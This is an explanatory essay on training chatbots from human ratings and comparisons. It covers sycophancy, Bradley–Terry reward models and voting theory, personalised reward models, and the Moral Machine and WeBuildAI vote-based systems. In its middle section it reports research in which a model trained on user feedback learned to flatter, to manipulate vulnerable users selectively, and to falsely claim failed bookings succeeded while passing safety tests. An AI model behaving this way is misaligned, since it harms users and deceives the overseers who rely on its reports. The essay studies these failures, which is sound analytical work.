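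To find out how often agreeing with a user's mistake scores higher than correcting it, the researchers took factual questions and added a mistaken suggestion from the user. For each question they generated 64 answers that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models, which learn from human judgments to score answers. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. Corrections scored higher on most of them, so human approval does not always favour flattery. When the researchers generated several new answers and kept the one with the highest score, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others.

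Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is worse when people rate answers to their own questions, because someone who holds a mistaken belief will approve of an answer that repeats it. They have not tested this. If they are right, thumbs ratings are especially vulnerable, as users normally rate answers to their own questions.

### Approval in the moment

A thumbs-up is explicit feedback, so it avoids some of the ambiguity of an angry reply on X. But it records only what a user thought of an answer at the time. Ruth might regret her rating a month later, after losing her savings, but the training data would still contain it.

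Ratings from real users suggest that this is a practical problem. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) identified conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower users, for example by distorting their beliefs or leading them to act against their own values. Users gave these conversations a higher proportion of thumbs-up ratings than conversations in general.

The researchers did not show that these users later changed their minds, and some may have had good reasons to be pleased. But the result means a company can't assume that harmful conversations will get bad ratings. People also seem to want something different when they think about AI in general. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which truthfulness was what people most often demanded of AI. Someone can sincerely want truthfulness and still give a thumbs up to a comforting falsehood,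 especially if they don't know it is false.

### An experiment with simulated users

Before the GPT-4o episode, Williams, Carroll and colleagues had studied the risks of training on user feedback in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with a small open model that had already had safety training. Other language models simulated users and rated its answers in conversations about personal problems, travel bookings, risky decisions and politics. After each round, the researchers trained the model on the ratings, then collected new conversations with the updated version.

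Within a few rounds, the model learned harmful behaviors that earned good ratings. It encouraged damaging habits and agreed with extreme political views. When a booking failed, it sometimes claimed success, because the simulated user could not see the error and disliked being told about errors.

At first, every simulated user could be led to approve of harmful behaviour, which is unrealistic for conversations about personal problems because many people would value difficult advice. The researchers therefore repeated that part of the experiment with only 2 percent of users vulnerable in this way. The model learned to recognize these users from their background information and gave them harmful encouragement, but still gave most other users appropriate advice. This happened even when the background information did not describe the vulnerable users as gullible.

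One model could treat people so differently because its answers depend on the information it has about the user. This also makes the problem hard to find. If the model harmed every vulnerable user and nobody else, an inspector who read 50 random conversations would expect to see one bad case.

Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. They first mixed standard safety examples into the training data, up to 75 percent of it in some runs. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could have given its developers false confidence. They also used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. That often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of their trips, for instance by mentioning bad weather. Published tests for sycophancy and toxicity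 often showed little or no change after training on user feedback.

No real people took part, and the researchers chose situations in which they expected trouble. Their results show that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it would do so in a commercial chatbot. The effect also appeared in other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards. GPT-4o's flattery was much less selective, which probably helped OpenAI notice it within days.

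The researchers expect ratings from paid annotators to be harder to exploit than ratings from users. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general.

### How much sycophancy comes from ratings

Chatbots can also learn to flatter before they receive any human ratings. Yang and colleagues studied three small models whose developers had published a version from each stage of training. They tested whether a model abandoned a correct answer under pressure, echoed a user's opinions, or protected the self-image of someone asking for advice.

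Every model's sycophancy score before training on human preferences was at least 92 percent of its score afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The sycophancy more likely came from the previous stage, in which models learn from example answers.

This is good evidence against blaming ratings for all sycophancy. However, many of the example answers came from larger commercial models that had already been through preference training, so human approval may have influenced the small models indirectly. Older evidence also conflicts. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports that one team found sycophancy in models that had learned only from general text, but that a later check of OpenAI's models at that stage did not reproduce the result.

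OpenAI's explanation for April 2025 could still be correct. Yang and colleagues measured where sycophancy first appears, while OpenAI was explaining why one version of GPT-4o flattered people more than the previous one. A change in the reward signals could have caused that increase even if the model was already somewhat sycophantic.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined people's preferences directly, using three large collections in which people compared chatbot answers. They measured how much more often people chose the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one. The table gives the difference in percentage points.

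| Collection | Who compared the answers | All claims by users | Correct factual claims | False claims about moral or personal matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and part of it comes from cases where the user was right. More worryingly, Chatbot Arena's voters, whose situation most resembles that of people rating ChatGPT, strongly favoured agreement with false moral and personal claims (last column). Annotators for Community Alignment, a dataset designed to study diverse values, slightly favoured disagreement with such claims.

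The collections differ in their questions, instructions and participants, so the comparison doesn't show which of these caused the difference. It does show that people who judge chatbot answers don't always favor flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest recruiting more representative annotators and checking that the data contains enough cases where the user is wrong.

### Memory and personal profiles

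After withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised more personalisation, including a choice of default personalities. Personalisation is riskier in a chatbot than in a spam filter, because information about users makes it easier to tell them what they want to hear.

OpenAI reported in 2025 that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but said it had no evidence of a broad increase. Researchers have since found increases in many models, though not all. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 people use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. They then gave five models information from these conversations and asked them for advice on personal disputes. Adding a profile of the user based on the conversations increased excessive agreement by 45 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 percent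 for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change.

The participants were American college students, but the conversations were real. Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a larger and more artificial test with invented users and 14 models. Each question encouraged the model to agree with something a particular user might believe. Adding a one-paragraph profile of that user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the effect came from information that fitted the user, not simply from the extra text.

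*Recalling Too Well* (2026) found that chatbot memory systems that extract facts from past conversations increased sycophancy more than giving the model the full chat history did. The paper suggests keeping the chatbot's own replies in the record or summarising the history. Keeping the replies might help because a memory that stores only Ruth's belief in her betting plan would omit the warning she received.

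A company could go further and train a personal model on each user's ratings. Ruth's approval would then no longer make the chatbot more flattering to Greta, but Ruth would still get bad advice about her betting.

### Combining ratings with other signals

Defenders of thumbs ratings can reply that no company needs to train on them alone. OpenAI still considers them useful and says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. It also says that another reward signal had kept sycophancy under control before April. The obvious remedy is to combine ratings with signals that measure accuracy and safety.

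Whether this works depends partly on the weights. Suppose a training system scores each of the two answers to Ruth by multiplying the share of users who would press thumbs up by a weight, then adding its other signals. The figures are invented.

| Answer | Other signals | Share of thumbs-up | Score with weight 0.5 | Score with weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns Ruth about the risk | 0.8 | 50% | 1.05 | 1.30 |
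| Praises her plan | 0.5 | 90% | 0.95 | 1.40 |

With a weight of 0.5 the warning scores higher, and above 0.75 the praise does. The company has to choose the weight itself, as with the weights in X's feed.

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026), a theoretical paper, makes the stronger objection that no amount of preference data can eliminate sycophancy, because asking which answer is better reduces everything a person values to a single choice. Agreement tends to correlate with perceived quality, so a model can learn to agree with the person instead of giving the good answer they wanted. The paper is right that collecting more biased ratings would not remove the bias. But it goes too far if it means that all comparisons favour flattery, since the Community Alignment annotators slightly preferred answers that challenged false moral and personal claims.

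The other signals need to be free of the same bias. Companies increasingly use language models as judges, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether those judges might reward flattery too. They had a language model write scoring instructions for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, chosen because they seemed likely to favour sycophancy. Some of the instructions rewarded agreement outright. Those for social harmony favoured avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong.

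The researchers then trained a small model with each set of instructions, and again with instructions that favoured the opposite value. Emphasising the 20 values produced inappropriate agreement in 39.9 percent of answers on average, compared with 36.9 percent for their opposites. For 20 values chosen at random, the effects went in both directions. The difference is small, but adding a signal for "supportiveness" could therefore strengthen the bias it was supposed to balance.

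A penalty for sycophancy is more direct. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. In the simple case above, it equals the extra reward for agreeing. They did not test their version, but they cite an experiment in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. Applying the penalty requires detecting when a user is wrong and when an answer agrees with the user, and a model may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

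OpenAI's plan to reward long-term satisfaction would help with answers that people soon regret. It would help less when someone never discovers that the advice was bad, or when the chatbot has changed their preferences, as a social media feed can.

Ratings may be safer as a warning than as a training reward. Trial users had liked the updated model, but user feedback after its release helped OpenAI see the problem and decide to withdraw the update. A company can investigate a sudden rise in complaints without training its model to avoid them, and it should investigate a sudden rise in praise too.

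The Model Spec, OpenAI's written principles for its models, already discouraged sycophancy before the update. That rule covered how ChatGPT should treat everyone, and users who pressed thumbs up were rating a response, not asking OpenAI to drop the rule. OpenAI said in its first post that it was also exploring "democratic feedback" on ChatGPT's default behaviour, which would mean asking people about the rule itself.

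## Training a chatbot on many people's comparisons

A thumbs-up rates a single answer, but most reward models learn from comparisons, in which a rater reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that comparisons are appealing because people recognise good behaviour far more easily than they can define it. A developer collects comparisons from many raters and fits one reward model to all of them. The model gives each answer a single score even when the raters disagree, so the fitting procedure is an aggregation rule for their preferences, whether or not anyone chose it for that purpose.

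### From comparisons to scores

The standard method is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives every answer a reward and predicts choices from the difference between two rewards:

probability of preferring A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(reward of B − reward of A))

If answers A and B have equal rewards, the chance that a rater chooses A is 50 percent. If A's reward is higher by 1, the chance is 73 percent, and if it is higher by 3, the chance is 95 percent. Training the reward model adjusts the rewards to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. In practice, the reward model is a language model that computes a reward from the text, so it can score answers that no rater has seen. RLHF then trains the chatbot to give high-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from how it answered before.

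The formula assumes that each answer has one true reward, which every rater perceives with some random error. If 55 percent of raters choose A over B, the model gives A a lead of 0.2 and attributes the other 45 percent's choices to random error. It would give A the same lead whether everyone found the two answers almost equally good or 55 percent loved A and 45 percent hated it. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes the result as the preferences of a "mythical" representative user.

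Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. The rater's identity is one example, and the rater's instructions can be another. In HH-RLHF, a dataset of comparisons from the AI company Anthropic, some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. A reward model trained on both sets cannot take into account which instructions a rater was following.

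### Pooled comparisons as an election

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that pooled Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by their Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to another answer, averaged over the other answers.

If an answer wins more often on average than the model predicts, raising its reward improves the fit, and if it wins less often, lowering its reward does. At the best fit, every answer's predicted average win rate therefore equals its actual one. Answers with higher rewards also have higher predicted win rates, so ranking answers by reward gives the same order as ranking them by actual average win rate. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen answers and a model that can give each answer any reward. According to Halpern and colleagues, Ernst Zermelo had already derived the underlying equation in a 1929 paper on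 tournament results.

For example, suppose someone asks a chatbot how an accumulator bet works. Answer A explains the bet without a warning, B adds a sentence about the risk of losing money, and C adds a long warning. From best to worst, 55 percent of the raters rank the answers A, B, C, and 45 percent rank them B, C, A. The last column shows the best Bradley–Terry fit.

| Pair | Raters who prefer the first answer | Model's prediction |
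|---|---|---|
| A or B | 55% | 37% |
| A or C | 55% | 73% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

A beats both B and C by 55 to 45, so it is the Condorcet winner, the option that a majority prefers to each of the others. But the average win rates are 0.55 for A, 0.725 for B and 0.225 for C, so B gets the highest reward. The model predicts that 37 percent of raters prefer A to B, when 55 percent do. More data would not correct this, because no set of three rewards can reproduce all three percentages.

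Choosing B is not obviously a mistake, because everyone ranks it first or second, while 45 percent rank A last. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers over polarising ones, which critics say rewards blandness. Many people would still prefer the Borda count here to a decision by bare majority.

The influence of C is harder to defend. If the developer drops C from the comparisons, A beats B by 55 to 45 and gets the higher reward, even though nobody's opinion of A or B has changed and C was never going to win. A language model often produces many versions of the same answer, so chance can determine which answers the raters compare and how many near-copies they see. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that adding near-copies can change the rewards of other answers. They also describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers in crowded regions,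 but somebody has to choose how to measure the similarity between two answers.

The majority could also make A win by lying. If the 55 percent claimed to prefer the long warning to the short one, the average win rates would become 0.55 for A, 0.45 for B and 0.50 for C. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters generally have such an incentive to misreport their preferences. Paid raters may not care enough to lie, but an organised group of users might.

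Data cleaning can also change the winner. Halpern and colleagues report that, before training, many developers replace the raters' split on each pair with the majority's verdict. Training then follows Copeland's rule, which ranks answers by how many pairings they win, and A comes first. An engineer who removes minority labels as noise therefore changes the voting rule, which in this example removes the warning.

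Real reward models can behave worse than either rule. They score every answer with the same limited set of parameters, so changing one answer's score also changes others. Halpern and colleagues cite a proof that such a model can rank one answer above another even when every rater prefers the second. The proof constructs a special case and doesn't show how often this happens, but it means that actual training only approximates the Borda result.

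### Arrow's theorem

It would be natural to look for a voting rule without these faults. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule for combining people's rankings can meet all of these conditions for every possible set of rankings:

- It always produces a consistent group ranking, so if the group prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
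- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's ranking always decides the outcome.

The Borda count breaks the third condition, since how people rank C can determine whether A or B comes out ahead. Majority votes on each pair satisfy the third condition but can break the first. If a third of raters rank A over B over C, a third B over C over A, and a third C over A over B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A.

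The theorem does not show that all rules are equally bad, or that a rule will fail on the preferences people actually have, though it is often read that way. Majority votes cannot produce a cycle of this kind when the options lie on a scale, such as the length of a warning, and each person likes options less the further they lie to either side of an ideal point. The 55–45 example also has no cycle.

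In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) uses the theorem to argue against pooling preferences. She concedes that its formal conditions do not transfer directly, because RLHF fits continuous rewards to probabilistic choices, and concludes only that no way of combining differing preferences is neutral about values. That conclusion is reasonable, but it supports choosing a shared rule openly at least as much as giving up on shared rules.

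Arrow's theorem also applies only to rules that use rankings. A rule could avoid the impossibility by using how much each person gained from each option, measured on a common scale, but comparisons don't supply that information.

### How much each person cares

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college admissions chatbot on its customers' preferences, including whether they want to hear about the Pell Grant, American aid for students from low-income families. Most customers are well off and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. This hurts the students who need the grant much more than it helps the majority.

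Suppose 20 percent of the customers have low incomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, an answer about the grant is worth 1 to them and 0 to everyone else. An answer about application essays is worth 0 to them and 0.1 to the other 80 percent. If everyone chooses the answer that helps them more, the essay answer wins by 80 to 20, even though its average benefit is only 0.08, compared with 0.20 for the grant answer.

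Real choices are less predictable, which helps somewhat, because people choose less consistently when they hardly care. Gölz and colleagues model this by giving each person their own Bradley–Terry model, in which a number β sets how reliably people choose the answer that is better for them. With β = 5, the low-income students pick the grant answer 99 percent of the time, while the others pick the essay answer only 62 percent. The pooled choices split almost exactly 50–50, so a developer would conclude that the two answers are equally good, although the grant answer produces two and a half times as much benefit.

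The average is also a debatable goal. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the raters and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but someone who cares about fairness would prefer the first. If each rater contributes a single comparison, a developer cannot distinguish a population that is indifferent between two answers from one split evenly between strong opposing views. Two comparisons per rater can be enough under some assumptions, provided the developer records which ones came from the same person.

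### How much benefit pooling can lose

Gölz and colleagues measure the loss by a training method's distortion, which is the highest average benefit any chatbot could have provided, divided by the average benefit that the trained chatbot does provide, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 would be perfect. If each rater makes one comparison, they prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below this limit when there are many possible answers:

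lowest possible distortion = (β ÷ 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) ÷ (1 − e^(−β))

For β = 5, this is about 2.5, which the Pell Grant example nearly reaches. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't lower it.

Without the penalty for drifting from the original model, RLHF has a higher distortion than this limit, but never more than the square of the limit, which is about 6.4 when β is 5. With the penalty, distortion can grow exponentially with β. For example, nearly everyone might love answer C, get a little from A and get nothing from B, while a tiny minority gets a great deal from B alone. If raters mostly compare A and B with C, both nearly always lose, but B can win slightly more often than A because its few supporters choose it over C. B then earns a higher reward than A. If the original chatbot almost never gave answer C, the penalty keeps the trained chatbot from giving it often, and training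 favours B over A, even though A would have helped far more people.

This example depends on the raters mostly seeing an answer that the chatbot rarely produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the compared answers appear as often as the original chatbot produces them. Developers who collect comparisons that way may avoid the worst losses, but they have no proof of it.

An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the lowest possible distortion, with or without the penalty. It uses no reward scores. Instead, training is a game between two chatbots, each trained to give answers that raters prefer to the other's. The solution is a way of answering that no rival can beat on average. When one answer beats all the others, the chatbot always gives it, so in the warning example it would give A. When preferences run in a circle, it picks at random among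 several answers.

These are worst-case guarantees in a mathematical model, and real losses could be much smaller. Nash learning also isn't the better choice in every case. In the warning example, if A is worth 0.6 to the majority and 0 to the minority, and B is worth 0.5 to the majority and 1 to the minority, the average benefit is 0.33 for A and about 0.73 for B. The Borda count picks B, even though A is the Condorcet winner.

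The problem also affects the rankings people use to choose a chatbot. Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two anonymous models, has ranked the models with the same Bradley–Terry formula. Gölz and colleagues show that the top-ranked model could in theory serve users much worse on average than a lower-ranked one, and that the ranking depends on which models the site pairs most often.

### Keeping the disagreement

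A developer can also try to preserve the disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to estimate a range of possible scores for each answer. On HH-RLHF, the range showed where helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. When the researchers favoured answers with less risk of a low score, the reward model preferred far fewer answers produced by jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training.

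Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, try to give each view its share of the chatbot's answers. They start from a near-tie in which slightly more than half the raters prefer one answer. Without a drift penalty, both RLHF and Nash learning give that answer every time, and a tiny shift in opinion would reverse the result. They propose two conditions to prevent this. The chance that the chatbot gives an answer should be at least some fraction of the share of people who rank that answer first, and a group's size should limit how much it can gain by lying about its preferences.

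Picking a rater at random and giving that person's favourite answer would meet both conditions perfectly, but the number of people who rank each answer first can't always be inferred from pooled comparisons. If half the raters rank A over B over C and half rank C over B over A, every pairing is a tie. If half rank B over A over C and half rank C over A over B, every pairing is still a tie, even though B is now the favourite of half the raters instead of none. Kim and colleagues therefore work out all the first-choice shares that could have produced the comparisons and choose a policy that satisfies weaker versions of both conditions.

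In the warning example, the shares can be recovered exactly. Everyone prefers B to C, so nobody ranks C first. Only 55 percent prefer A to B, so at most 55 percent can rank A first, and by the same reasoning at most 45 percent can rank B first. The shares must add up to 100 percent, so a fully proportional chatbot would leave out the warning 55 percent of the time and include the short one 45 percent of the time.

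Answering in proportion to the two groups' sizes is fair to the groups, but fewer users get their favourite answer. If the chatbot chooses at random for each user, the chance that a user gets their favourite is 0.55² + 0.45², or 50.5 percent, compared with 55 percent if it always gives A. Proportional answers make more sense when one person sees many of them, for instance when asking for ideas, or when users would lose something if a chatbot never expressed a minority view. The chatbot can give everyone their favourite only if it knows which group each user belongs to.

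### A reward model for each person

Few people will make enough comparisons to train a reward model from scratch. Researchers therefore use much the same design as the hybrid email filters, with a large shared part and a small personal one. In a common version, a shared model describes every answer by a set of features, and each user has a personal weight for each feature:

reward for a user = (weight 1 × feature 1) + (weight 2 × feature 2) + …

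The table applies this to the three betting answers, with invented weights for Omar and Greta. The first feature is 1 if the answer contains a warning, and the second is the number of sentences in the warning. Omar's weights are 0 and −1, and Greta's are +5 and −1.

| Answer | Contains a warning | Sentences of warning | Omar's reward | Greta's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | −1 | 4 |
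| C | 1 | 4 | −4 | 1 |

Omar ranks A over B over C, and Greta ranks B over C over A, so the same two features reproduce both groups' rankings. If these were the only two kinds of user, one choice between A and B would show which kind a new user was.

Variational preference learning, a 2024 method by Poddar and colleagues, uses a less transparent personal part. It summarises a person's comparisons as a short list of numbers, called a hidden variable, which the reward model takes as an input alongside the answer. According to *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026), the method needs to know which comparisons came from the same rater and requires a fixed number of them from each new user. It can also suffer from "posterior collapse", in which the reward model learns to ignore the hidden variable and scores answers much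 the same way for everyone.

Kalra and colleagues' own method can work with anonymous comparisons. It finds the main directions in which preferred and rejected examples differ, then estimates how much weight a new user gives each direction from any number of that user's choices. They report that it predicts preferences better than variational preference learning and takes less computation to train. However, they tested it on simulated driving and robot control, where a user might prefer speed to staying in the right-hand lane, so it may not transfer to chatbots.

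The evidence on whether personal models beat shared ones is mixed. Gârbacea cites improvements of 15 to 30 percent on LaMP, a benchmark for personalised language models. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, cites other research in which shared models often matched or exceeded personal ones. Dividing raters into a few groups is a compromise that requires fewer models than personalising for each rater, but Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, found little benefit from it. They split 21 raters of text summaries into two groups and trained a reward model for each. The group models predicted 53.2 and 52.7 percent of choices correctly, compared with 52.1 percent for a pooled model and 50 percent for guessing. These differences are weak evidence for grouping because they are small and reported without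 margins of error.

### When personal models can be learned

Kang tries to explain the mixed results with a condition he calls user diversity. The weights must vary enough across users to reveal every feature that could change which answer is best for someone. If everyone who disliked long answers also disliked formal ones to the same degree, their choices would reveal only the combined effect of length and formality. The system might then misjudge someone who dislikes long answers but likes formal ones.

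Kang proves that when the condition holds, a simple method that keeps using its current best estimate has only a limited total loss from poor recommendations, however long it runs. With stored data, cutting the remaining error to a tenth takes a roughly fixed number of extra comparisons, whereas an older analysis of shared models implied that it takes ten times as many comparisons in total. When the condition fails, the total loss of every method in a broad class grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of interactions.

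The proof assumes that each user's best answer beats the next best by at least a fixed margin. It relies heavily on this assumption, because the margin keeps small errors in the estimated rewards from changing the recommendation. But real users often find two answers about equally good. Kang's theorems also cover only a fixed set of users, while a chatbot constantly gets new ones.

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) study how to predict a new user's preferences in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*. They train a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, to infer these preferences from examples of the person's choices, without retraining it for each person. They prove that it can stay wrong about some people even with unlimited examples, because yes-or-no choices distort its estimate of how strong each preference is. To correct this, they add response times, since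 people tend to choose faster when they have a strong preference.

The paper overstates its result when it calls adaptation from choices alone fundamentally impossible, because the proof covers a simplified transformer with one layer. Gölz and colleagues note that if one person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, enough of them would reveal the differences between that person's rewards. So the limit comes from the simplified network, and a different method could do better with the same data. Response time, like other implicit feedback, is ambiguous. A rater may answer quickly because the choice is obvious or because he wants to finish work.

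*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) describes the most detailed recent test with a chatbot. The system tutors students who arrive one at a time and ask 24 questions each. For every question, it shows answers in two of six styles, such as a rigorous proof or worked examples, and the student picks one. The system learns what kinds of preferences students tend to have from completed sessions, then uses the current student's choices to infer which kind that student has.

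The researchers measured loss as how much worse the two displayed answers were than answers in the two best styles for that student and question. For three groups of students not involved in the design, the system eliminated 48, 44 and 46 percent of the loss from showing random pairs. That was 54 to 57 percent of the reduction achieved by a benchmark the researchers fitted to each student afterwards. This is a respectable result, given that the system started with no information about each student.

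A language model played all the students, following written descriptions of their tastes. To check the model's choices, two of the researchers judged 204 comparisons as they thought the described student would. The model agreed with one researcher 74 percent of the time and with the other 73 percent, while the researchers agreed with each other 69.6 percent of the time. The model is therefore about as good as a person at guessing what a fictional student would want. Real students' tastes may be less orderly, and may change when they find out which style helps them pass the exam.

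### Personalising instead of aggregating

Gârbacea argues that chatbots should learn individual preferences because an averaged model serves a typical user who may not exist. If 60 percent of people want direct answers and 40 percent want careful caveats, training on their pooled comparisons produces a chatbot that is direct with everyone. The problem grows with the number of such choices. If users split 60–40 on directness, formality and level of detail, and the three preferences are independent, only 22 percent are in the majority on all three. She adds that raters are disproportionately English-speaking, Western and educated, so the chatbot is less likely to suit people outside those groups.

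She calls personalisation a Pareto improvement, meaning that some people gain and nobody loses. This is persuasive for matters of style, since Omar loses nothing if Greta gets longer explanations. The benefit for neglected groups is less certain, because the shared features still come from the people who supplied the data. If too few raters care about something that matters to users in Lagos, the shared features will leave it out, and a personal weight cannot make up for that.

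The claim fails when an answer affects someone other than the person asking. Suppose the bookmaker asks the chatbot for a plan to buy email addresses and write to their owners. A personal reward model would learn that he likes effective plans, and Ines would get more unwanted mail. Her preferences wouldn't affect the model, because she isn't the user. A request for a convincing rumour about a neighbour raises the same problem. Pooled comparisons don't reliably protect third parties either, but raters with no stake in the bookmaker's plan are at least free to reject it.

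Personalisation can also harm the user through sycophancy, as with Ruth's betting plan. Halpern and colleagues mention that it could narrow what people read and reinforce what they already believe, and note that researchers have called for limits on personalisation.

Gârbacea accepts much of this. She lists filter bubbles and psychological manipulation among the dangers and proposes "bounded personalization", which would allow individual variation within safety constraints that apply to everyone. Both sides agree that there should be common limits and disagree mostly about how much they should cover. A developer still needs an aggregation rule, or some other authority, to set those limits.

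The warning about betting losses shows that it can be hard to decide what belongs inside the limits. Omar should be able to do without the warning if it is a matter of taste, but if it is there to protect people, letting each user turn it off defeats the purpose, because the heaviest gamblers may be the first to do so. Ruth might choose the answer without a warning every time, and a personal reward model trained on her choices would then remove it. She might still want the chatbot to warn everyone, including herself, just as she reads the betting newsletter but would like her provider to block it.

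## Predicting how each person would vote

A model trained only on what people pick for themselves could predict that they would vote against a rule they support. Researchers can avoid this mistake by asking people what should happen to everyone, for example which of several charities should receive a delivery of food. They then train a separate model on each person's answers and count the models' predictions as votes on new cases, since a million people cannot vote on every decision a machine makes.

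### The Moral Machine

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used answers from the Moral Machine, a website about self-driving cars. Visitors see a car whose brakes have failed and which must kill one of two groups, and they choose the outcome they would prefer. In one case, the groups are pedestrians crossing on a green light, including a female doctor and a cat, and passengers, including a girl and two elderly people. The researchers had about 18.3 million choices from 1.3 million visitors.

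They described each outcome with 23 numbers, such as how many women or doctors it involves and whether they are crossing legally. Each visitor's model has a weight for every number:

score of an outcome = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₂₃f₂₃

chance of choosing X over Z = Φ(score of X − score of Z)

Φ uses the bell curve to turn the difference into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50 percent, 1 gives 84 percent and 2 gives 98 percent. The formula closely resembles the Bradley–Terry formula, except that the program fits it to each visitor separately.

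A car about to crash has no time to run 1.3 million models. The researchers therefore averaged everyone's weights in advance into one summary model, and the car would choose the outcome with the highest score. They proved that most common voting rules, including the Borda count, would also select this outcome if the summary model described the voters correctly.

The proof is less reassuring than it sounds because averaging the weights has already resolved most of the disagreement. The table shows invented scores for three voters.

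| Voter | Score of swerving minus score of staying on course | Chance of voting to swerve |
|---|---|---|
| First | +1 | 84% |
| Second | +1 | 84% |
| Third | −3 | 0.1% |
| **Average** | **−0.33** | **56%** |

If the three models' predictions were counted as separate votes, swerving would get 56 percent of the expected vote. The summary model instead chooses to stay on course, because the third voter's large weights outweigh the other two voters'. People who answer very consistently get large weights, so this system gives them more influence.

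To find out how often this matters, the researchers compared the summary model's choices with a Borda count of votes sampled from the individual models. In 3,000 test cases, the two methods gave the same result 98.2 percent of the time with two options and 95.1 percent with ten. Conflicts like the one in the table are therefore rare, but the test only compared models with other models, and nobody knows how the 1.3 million visitors would have voted on those cases.

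The individual models are probably inaccurate. Each visitor made about 14 choices on average, too few to estimate 23 weights accurately. In a simulation with 20 features and known preferences, models trained on 30 choices per voter picked the right winner from five options 74.6 percent of the time, and 100 choices raised this to 88.2 percent. Noothigattu and colleagues accept that 14 choices may not be enough. They point to later work in which each visitor's model also learns from everyone else's choices, as in the hybrid spam filters. That approach predicted Moral Machine answers better.

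The visitors at least answered a question about what cars should do, so their choices suit a collective decision better than Omar's spam report does. But as *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) points out, the site was originally meant to describe people's preferences, and some of its creators later proposed using the data to automate decisions. Visitors might have answered more carefully if they had known that cars could act on the result.

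### A food charity's donors, drivers and staff

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) tried the method with people who knew the decision well. The Pittsburgh charity 412 Food Rescue takes surplus food from shops and other donors, and volunteers drive it to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Its dispatchers chose a recipient for each donation by hand, and 20 percent of the organisations got 70 percent of the donations. Spreading the food more fairly could mean longer drives for volunteers, and employees were unsure how to balance fairness against distance.

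Over a year, the researchers built 23 models of donors, volunteers, charity employees and people who worked for the recipient organisations. Each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients that differed in facts such as travel time, the local poverty rate and the number of weeks since the last donation. A program learned a weight for each fact, much as the Moral Machine system did. Participants who continued also wrote their own rules that gave points to each fact, and most then answered more comparisons to retrain the learned model.

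Fifteen people went on to check both models. The researchers tested the models on 50 new comparisons and showed the models to the participants as unlabelled graphs. They went through every case where the two models disagreed with each other or with the person's answer. Ten people then chose the learned model to represent them, and five chose the rules they had written.

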